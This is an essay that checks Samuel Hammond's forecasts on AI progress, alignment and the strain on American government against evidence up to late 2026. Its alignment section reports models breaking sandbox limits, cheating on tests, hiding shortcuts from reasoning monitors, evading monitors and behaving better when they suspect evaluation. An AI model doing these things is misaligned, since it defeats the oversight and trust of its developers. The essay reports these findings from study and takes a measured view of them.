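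Hammond also said in the interview that developers would "do better than brute force". He compared AI research to oil exploration, where an economist can predict that high prices will lead to new supply without knowing that fracking will provide it. Likewise, he expected the rush of money and talent to produce better designs, whatever those turned out to be. This argument has held up better than the Direct Approach, which barely covers reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan points out that the loss from the first stage doesn't depend on the second.

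### Acceleration, and work that a machine can check

Hammond wrote in his 2024 theses that AI progress was accelerating and that the previous twelve months would be the slowest for the foreseeable future. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote a detailed reply to the theses on LessWrong, gave this about an 85% chance of holding for five years, counting only publicly available models.

The predicted speed-up has happened so far. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the most recent two years as in the two before. It dates the change to April 2024, the month before Hammond published the theses. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures and links it to models trained to reason at length. The index has no natural unit, so "twice as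 fast" partly reflects how Epoch AI built the scale.

Progress may have accelerated further in 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's own version of the index steepened by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3 around the release of Mythos Preview in April, depending on where the company placed the break. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous four years. The Direct Approach extrapolates loss, though OpenAI measured it on its own code and not on general text. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds "and are getting harder to measure", so later comparisons may be less certain.

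Hammond predicted on the AI Summer podcast that fields with automatic verifiers would advance very fast. Metacast's *Sam Hammond on getting government ready for AI* (2025) dates the episode to 20 January 2025. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and where software can do this, a model can be trained on millions of attempts without a person marking them. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model four months before the episode, so the method was already public, though its best results came later.

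Mathematics is the clearest test, because programs such as Lean can check every step of a proof. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). AI systems then settled questions that had been open for decades:

- In November Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, with versions for Lean, as Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).
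- In December a Claude model constructed a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.
- Two days later OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

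The Remote Labor Index covers work that is much harder to check. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

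Hammond was therefore right about the order, since AI has come close to the top score on a very hard mathematics test while still failing at most of the freelance projects. But its score on those projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, so the lack of an automatic verifier has slowed progress less than his prediction might suggest. The freelance result is also relevant to the 2029 date, because an AI that fails at most such projects isn't yet indistinguishable from humans on most tasks.

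### Open-weight models

In Part III, Hammond forecasts that the gap between open and proprietary models will have widened by the early 2030s, for two reasons. Scaling brings diminishing returns, so each further improvement will demand far more computing power, and the risk of regulation and lawsuits will drive the most ambitious open projects underground.

This forecast is not yet due, and neither reason has had the expected effect so far. When Hammond wrote, open models were more than a year behind the best closed models. Meta matched the original GPT-4 with an open-weight model in July 2024, sixteen months after OpenAI released it. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind. They come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight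 Models?* (2026). If progress speeds up, however, the same lag in months will represent a larger difference in ability.

The gap could still widen for a reason Hammond didn't give. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

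In the theses, Hammond also predicts that many supporters of open models will change their minds once they see what future models can do. Mowshowitz gave this about a 25% chance, taking "many" to mean roughly half. Mark Zuckerberg, a prominent supporter who defended open models at length in 2024, has changed his position somewhat, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Without a survey of other supporters, the prediction is too vague to judge.

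### Runaway improvement and robots

In Hammond's default scenario, AGI does not immediately lead to a "hard take-off", in which AI improves itself so quickly that it soon far surpasses people. He reasons that shortages of data and computing power limit how much further loss can fall as models get bigger. The prediction can't be tested until AGI arrives, but his reasoning already looks weaker, because loss is falling faster than before and much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and reinforcement learning.

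AI is also doing more of the research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. It based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

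People disagree about whether such gains could lead to further gains without more chips. Some algorithms greatly improve efficiency only in large training runs. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a technique improves efficiency by 10% in a small run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Some apparent progress in algorithms would then come from growing computing power, and would stop if that growth stopped. Davidson expects this to slow progress only slightly, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing power grows little in that time. If so, Hammond needs a better reason for expecting a gradual transition.

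Hammond may have forecast general-purpose robotics too late. In Part III, he forecasts that it will arrive between 2036 and 2039, when one trained model can control machines of many shapes after a little practice. He reasoned that robotics, like language processing before large models, used a dozen specialised methods that one general method would replace. He conceded in the 2023 interview that it "may end up happening sooner than I project". In September 2025, Google DeepMind presented Gemini Robotics 1.5, a model that could transfer skills learned on one type of robot to another, including a humanoid. This is an early form of what he described, a decade ahead of his dates. He also forecast mass production of cheap general-purpose robots, which is not yet due.

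### Does alignment get easier with scale?

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. In Hammond's default scenario, alignment "turns out to get easier with scale", and the biggest models prove "eminently controllable". Institutions still break down in this scenario, even though AI does what its users ask.

He admitted in the 2023 interview that he was partly imagining a case in which alignment is easy, but he also gave reasons to expect it. One was that language models are sensitive to context and to what people mean, unlike the machine early writers on alignment had feared, which would follow instructions literally and disastrously. He also thought that large models form internal concepts similar to human ones, which would make them less alien. He saw good progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

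The interviewer, Gus Docker, objected that a model can say the right things without having learned the right aims. Hammond agreed and said that training on human approval isn't alignment. He compared it to dogs evolving to look guilty because people reward them for it. He also limited his claim to AI of roughly human level. He said some of his reasoning might fail for models "bigger than all the brains combined" with "strong situational awareness", meaning a good understanding of their own circumstances. He did not expect such models this decade.

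Hammond repeated the claim in June 2025, in Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, saying that more powerful models had "in some senses" become easier to align and that the best were far more controllable than those of two or three years earlier. He added that reinforcement learning would open up "a whole host of other problems". Aza Raskin, one of the hosts, replied that OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, deceived people more than earlier models had. Hammond answered that such problems were not insurmountable, and that ordinary access controls could contain a system even if nobody fully understood how it worked.

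Later results partly support both of them. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported that a new training method had cut o3's covert rule-breaking in tests from 13% to 0.4%. The retrained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain some of the improvement.

The newest models show the same combination. Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But when the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming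 harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. Its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), also reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so the low rates could understate the problem. They still provide some evidence, because suspecting a test is different from being sure of one, and the models did not hide every fault. But this evidence becomes less informative as models get better at recognising tests, and Hammond named situational awareness as one of the conditions under which his optimism might prove wrong.

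Reading a model's reasoning is only a partial remedy. Google once accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), the company reports that the model then discussed shortcuts 61% less often, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

There is also little sign that scale caused the improvement. Mythos 5 was a leading model and broke the rules far more often than its successor, which suggests that Anthropic changed its training. Models from different companies also vary widely. In tests for Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. If size were the main influence, leading models of the same period should cheat at more similar rates.

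Hammond's forecast is for 2028 to 2031, so it is too early to judge. The results so far support a narrower claim, that developers can train away much of the misconduct they know how to measure. Access controls, his fallback, also have a mixed record, given that OpenAI had to pause its training in September after a model gained internet access.

### What Hammond now means by superintelligence

The default scenario ends just before 2045, when engineers finish the first big training run for a superintelligence on a machine billions of times more powerful than all human brains combined. Hammond told Docker he was "a little bit tongue in cheek" about this part, but he did place superintelligence in the 2040s.

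In his theses, Hammond also calls building a unified superintelligence "an ideological goal, not a fait accompli". Daniel Barcay, Raskin's co-host, read out this line in 2025, and Hammond explained that businesses want AI for office work, weather forecasts or protein research. He saw no comparable demand for a single agent far superior to people in every way, and thought that whether anyone built one would depend on the heads of a few companies.

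In November 2026 Hammond wrote that frontier models are "already Super Intelligent by any commonsense definition". This is almost two decades earlier than he had forecast, mostly because he was using a looser definition. Agents that beat experts in several respects could exist in 2026 without contradicting anything he had said about 2045, and he had always expected demand for capable agents. The post was also partly publicity for the term "SI", and came with a browser extension that replaces "AI" with "SI" on every web page.

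One part of it does look like a change of forecast. Hammond writes that these systems "may soon surpass humans in literally every cognitive domain", which is close to the older meaning of superintelligence. He also calls AI that automates its own research an urgent question, whereas in Part III he described shortages of data and computing as holding progress back. He gives no new date, but "may soon" is hard to reconcile with a first training run in the mid-2040s. He does not withdraw the thesis that a unified superintelligence is a choice. The systems he describes work in large teams, and a company could keep improving them for ordinary commercial reasons without setting out to build the single, all-surpassing agent he had in mind.

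## Whether government keeps pace with AI

Hammond's forecasts about government begin in 2028, so almost none of them is due. In the default scenario, lawsuits, filings and business activity outgrow the public bodies that the United States built between the 1930s and the 1960s. Part III dates the main steps:

| Period | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028–2031 | Congress panics and ad hoc bills go nowhere | Many proposals, no federal law on frontier AI companies |
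| 2028–2031 | The White House and Congress start to regulate those companies | Three states have acted; the federal accord is voluntary |
| 2032–2035 | AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and disputes move to private arbitration | Many more plaintiffs without lawyers, but cases take about as long as before |
| 2032–2035 | Agencies lose track of the economy, and private regulation grows | Record information requests and fewer staff |
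| 2036–2039 | State capacity depends on private firms | Already visible in defence and weather forecasting |
| 2040 | The US government has changed beyond recognition | Too vague to judge |

Hammond makes the same argument in his 2024 theses, without giving dates. He writes that the rapid spread of agents with roughly human-level reasoning and planning is "likely sufficient to destabilize most existing U.S. institutions", and that farming, printing and industrialisation all brought regime changes "to varying degrees". To keep up, he writes, government needs "firmware-level" reform, by which he means fundamental changes to the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and the structure of agencies.

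### Courts

Hammond expects people using AI to flood institutions with more requests than they can handle, as in a denial-of-service attack on a website, even if nobody acts maliciously. He told the Center for Humane Technology in June 2025 that if everyone has an AI lawyer, everyone can sue constantly, and courts will be overwhelmed unless they adopt some form of AI judge. He doubted that they would do so in time, since they still employ human stenographers.

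Federal courts are a good place to look for early signs of AI's effects because they keep records of every civil case. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million filings from 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% after it. The share had been almost flat, then climbed by about three percentage points a year and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. One would expect a gradual climb if people were slowly discovering a new tool. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found a very similar rise, concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents.

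But the total caseload barely changed. In Cohen-Sasson's figures, average filings rose from 36,697 to 37,765 a quarter, or 2.9%. People without lawyers filed about 2,300 more cases a quarter, and lawyers filed about 1,000 fewer.

Most of the extra work arises within cases. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*, Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025 self-represented plaintiffs were generating 158% more docket entries in the first 180 days than before AI. Each entry records a motion, response or order that takes up somebody's time. Yet cases took about as long as before, so the courts were absorbing the work.

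Cohen-Sasson does not claim that AI caused the rise, but the text of the complaints suggests that it contributed. In Shah and Levy's sample, an AI detector flagged 18% of federal complaints from 2026, compared with one in 800 from before 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined in Santa Clara County, California. Such estimates can depend heavily on the detector's settings. By changing them, the Stanford researchers could make one detector flag anything from 10% to 98% of the same complaints. They calibrated their own estimate on filings with invented citations, which almost certainly involved AI.

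Hammond expected valid filings to cause the overload, but many of the new ones are weak. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that looked AI-written and 53.6% of the others. A case that a judge can dismiss early takes less of the court's time than one that goes to trial. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that self-represented litigants still very rarely win. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* is more hopeful, and suggests from the same data that AI may be helping people reach court without a lawyer.

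Some courts are under much heavier pressure, only partly because of AI. Colorado's chief federal magistrate judge expects civil filings to double to 7,000 in 2026, according to Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026). He attributes this to immigrants challenging their detention and to AI-assisted suits.

Hammond thinks the overflow from overloaded courts will go to private arbitration, where AI judges could read vast amounts of evidence and decide a case in an afternoon. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes, with a human arbitrator reviewing each decision. This is an early version of what he described, but nothing so far suggests that overloaded courts are sending it cases.

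### Agencies

Outside the courts, the clearest overload is in requests for public records. Federal agencies received a record 1.7 million in 2025, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026). David Cuillier, a researcher at the University of Florida, concluded that AI had written all or part of at least 29% of the requests that the Department of Education received in July 2026. Before 2025 the share was close to zero. Companies that turn public records into sales leads also send many requests, and one of them, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 a day. In Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people, the clerk who answers such requests also handles the town's budgets and tax disputes.

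The federal backlog also reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. But Shaw (2026) reports in *Is There Anyone Who Can Respond to My FOIA Requests?* that more than 600 of the federal information specialists who answer requests have resigned or lost their jobs since January 2025. The backlog figures don't distinguish the effect of that loss from the effect of AI.

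Procurement offices have a similar problem. AI-generated replies now swamp agencies when they ask companies what they could supply. A Transportation Department official said a government-wide response was taking shape, according to *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* (Wilkinson, 2026). *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website* (Robles, 2026) reports that the health department is testing AI to process records requests. Some states have instead passed laws that make such requests easier to refuse.

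Hammond also forecasts that the tax agency's audit rate will collapse in the early 2030s, as income shifts from labour to capital and AI accountants make everyone's taxes more complicated. The rate may fall sooner because the agency has fewer revenue agents, the staff who carry out audits. The Treasury's inspector general found that it had lost 31% of them by March 2025.

Hammond forecasts that new drugs will pile up at the regulator and that states will pass "right to try" laws to get around it. Montana partly did this in 2025 by letting licensed clinics sell drugs that have passed only the first phase of trials. But such laws predate his forecast, and AI did not prompt them. Most states had one by 2018, when Congress passed a national version.

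### Congress, the states and the White House

Hammond expected the federal government to begin regulating frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable models, by the early 2030s. State legislatures moved first, which his scenario does not anticipate. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the three main laws:

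| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

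Congress has passed nothing comparable. Its best-known AI law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a tax bill. Hammond had said a month earlier that the moratorium rested on a faulty assumption, because general laws on health care, finance and education slow AI more than laws about AI do.

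The White House has preferred voluntary measures. In October 2026 President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). A few days earlier Trump had announced that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to, in effect, police themselves. Hammond's scenario includes mandatory safety evaluations by this stage of regulation, so the accord would not fulfil his forecast even if it lasted until 2028.

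He also predicts that AI will eventually reshuffle the politics of Congress and make stalled reforms possible. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible coalitions. In one, progressive Democrats and populist Republicans join to restrain technology companies and slow AI development. In the other, pragmatists from both parties promote AI adoption. Either would cut across party lines as Hammond expects, but neither has yet passed a major law.

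In the theses he sets a much higher standard, writing that Congress will need to be more productive than at any time since Franklin Roosevelt, who signed fifteen major laws in his first hundred days. Mowshowitz doubted this in *I got 95 theses but a glitch ain't one*. There is some reason for doubt, because agencies can do a lot under old laws. For example, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under its existing consumer protection powers, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

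But new laws can also go out of date quickly, which supports Hammond's view. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan says Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer, so the definition may have missed some leading models in the law's first year. A legislature that has to revise such definitions every year or two would need to work much faster than Congress does now, though not necessarily at Roosevelt's pace.

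### Dependence on private companies

By the late 2030s, Hammond writes, the state's remaining capacity will be "alarmingly derivative on the private sector", with large projects going to companies such as Amazon, Google, Palantir and SpaceX. Much of this was already true in 2023. Amazon had provided the CIA's cloud computing for almost a decade, and SpaceX had been carrying NASA's astronauts since 2020.

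This dependence has since deepened. In August 2025 the US Army announced a ten-year agreement with Palantir, which sells data and AI software. The Army can spend up to $10 billion under the agreement but has not committed to spending that much. The deal merged 75 existing contracts, which may get the Army a better price but also makes Palantir harder to replace.

Weather forecasting is a more direct test, because Hammond predicts that private sensors and satellites will displace the value of the National Weather Service between 2032 and 2035. The service's National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts about as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones. According to Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026),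 DeepMind's model also predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts through 6 September of the 2026 season, by up to 30% at five days.

So a private company already does part of the work better than the public agency. But the agency still issues the forecasts and warnings, and Google trained its model on weather records that public bodies collect and maintain. If the government stopped collecting them, Google's model would get worse too. For now, the center has become more capable by relying on Google, which is close to the adoption Hammond recommends.

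### DOGE and "firmware-level" reform

The main test of Hammond's call for deep reform is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 and Elon Musk unofficially led until May. Hammond was optimistic about DOGE before it began. In June 2025 he called its results "a huge mixed bag", but he still thought that staying in the narrow corridor would take "something like DOGE", free of the political constraints that usually block reform.

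Hammond said DOGE was partly a tool for the president's agenda and targeted the foreign aid agency first because Trump had ordered a pause in foreign aid. He also said useful modernisation was happening out of sight. The health department's chief information officer, a friend of his, was trying to fix a system in which staff could not share files because parts of the department used different software. Hammond thinks government needs to solve such problems before AI agents can take over the work of hundreds of thousands of employees.

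Outside assessments are harsher. Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding?* (2025) found that DOGE made cuts without understanding what agencies were for, and often on doubtful legal grounds. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* concludes that the cuts removed the people who were bringing AI into government. DOGE took over the US Digital Service, the White House's technology team. Projects such as a free system for filing taxes directly with the government stopped. A later campaign to recruit technologists has helped, but Brookings considers it insufficient. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Digital Service Retros* adds that state and local governments were investing in digital teams over the same period.

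The government's record on Hammond's four areas of reform is uneven. The administration closed the foreign aid agency, began rewriting the procurement rules and moved to make officials in policy roles easier to dismiss. Only Congress can change the 1946 statute that governs administrative procedure, and it has not done so.

DOGE fits poorly with the default scenario, in which judicial review, the Senate filibuster and public sector unions hold up American reform, because it got round many of these obstacles within weeks. It then damaged some of the capacity that Hammond wanted to build, which suggests that removing obstacles is not enough, since agencies also need people who know how their systems work.

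### A president in control of the executive

In Part I, Hammond wrote that presidential power had reached its lowest point, and suggested that "an originalist King" might "reassert the unitary executive" and bring on a crisis. The unitary executive is the theory that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch, including the power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. In 1935 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect some of them from dismissal.

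Later events fit the first half of this image. In 2025 Trump removed members of several independent agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the National Labor Relations Board. The Supreme Court issued interim orders that let the removals stand while the lawsuits continued, though it treated the Federal Reserve as a special case. By the time the justices heard arguments in December 2025 on whether to overturn the 1935 precedent, the president already had much of this control in practice.

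Hammond's remark was more a simile than a forecast, and he didn't specify what would count as a crisis. The Supreme Court was also moving in this direction before he wrote. In 2020 it struck down the protection against dismissal for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

By June 2025 Hammond thought the Trump administration was attempting a "constitutional reset" like those under Lincoln and Roosevelt. He disagreed with parts of its programme, including trade and immigration, but thought somebody had to be able to reorganise a bureaucracy that otherwise runs on autopilot. Schneier on Security's *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) argues that Musk's vision of AI in government had more to do with consolidating power than with helping the public. If so, the near-term danger is closer to Hammond's Leviathan than to the fragmentation he expects in the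 United States.

### Estonia, the Emirates and perfect enforcement

In a February 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Hammond again discussed private alternatives to government functions and the overloading of courts and regulators. He also considered what happens when AI makes it possible to enforce existing laws almost perfectly.

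Overload and perfect enforcement seem to conflict, since an agency that can't read its post is unlikely to catch every offence. Both could occur in the same country if some agencies adopt AI and others don't. Police with automated cameras might enforce every traffic rule while a labour regulator falls years behind. Allowing for both makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, unless Hammond predicts which agencies will face which outcome.

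Hammond looks to Estonia for a remedy. He describes its government as an API, an interface through which one program can request data or services from another. Estonia has linked its public databases in this way since 2001. A citizen's AI agent could in principle deal directly with the state's software, which can handle far more requests than a human clerk. This would help more with permits and tax returns than with lawsuits, where somebody still has to weigh the evidence.

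His other example is the United Arab Emirates, which he presents as a preview of government in a society without scarcity. When the interviewer raised the treatment of guest workers, Hammond replied that conditions were better than in some neighbouring states. A reader objected that the country is probably supporting a militia responsible for mass killings in Sudan. Hammond was warier in 2023, when Part III put "Gulf-style monarchy" in the same category as a "Chinese-style police state".

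### Is AI changing the regime?

Hammond's central claim is almost impossible to refute if "regime change" is used in his broad sense, because some governing arrangement is always being replaced somewhere. A narrower claim can be tested, namely that AI will overload particular public bodies and that people will then turn to private substitutes.

Early evidence from courts and records offices supports the first step, but very little evidence supports the second. Public bodies have responded to the new demand by automating, hiring or restricting access, and more self-represented plaintiffs are going to public courts than before. Hammond's theory of transaction costs may have missed that AI makes it easier to use the state as well as to bargain privately. So far, people have more visibly used AI to deal with the state.

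Another objection is that AI may have had little to do with the largest political changes since 2023. The campaign for presidential control of the agencies goes back to the 1980s, and the staff cuts of 2025 were a political decision. Hammond has a reply in Part II, where he describes populist leaders who promise to reset the system as a symptom of institutions that no longer fit their technology. But that argument is about the internet and digital technology in general, so it would explain Trump's election in 2016 as well as it explains his election in 2024. It also doesn't separate AI's effect from the effects of immigration, inflation or distrust of elites.

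His premise that AI spreads faster in the private sector also needs better evidence. The Government Accountability Office counted 32 uses of generative AI at selected federal agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. This count grew rapidly from a very low base, and it can't be compared directly with the share of American businesses that use AI, which is a quarter. Brookings' account of DOGE suggests that the speed of adoption depends heavily on whom the government employs, which can change with an election.

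The thesis about human-level agents remains untested, because AI still fails at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The weaker agents of 2026 have strained some institutions without destabilising them. Federal courts will be one of the earliest tests. If the share of self-represented plaintiffs keeps rising and cases begin to take much longer, the overload Hammond forecast for 2032 to 2035 will seem to be arriving early. If the courts use AI to sort and answer filings and avoid such delays, they will have shown that a public institution can solve the problem he describes.
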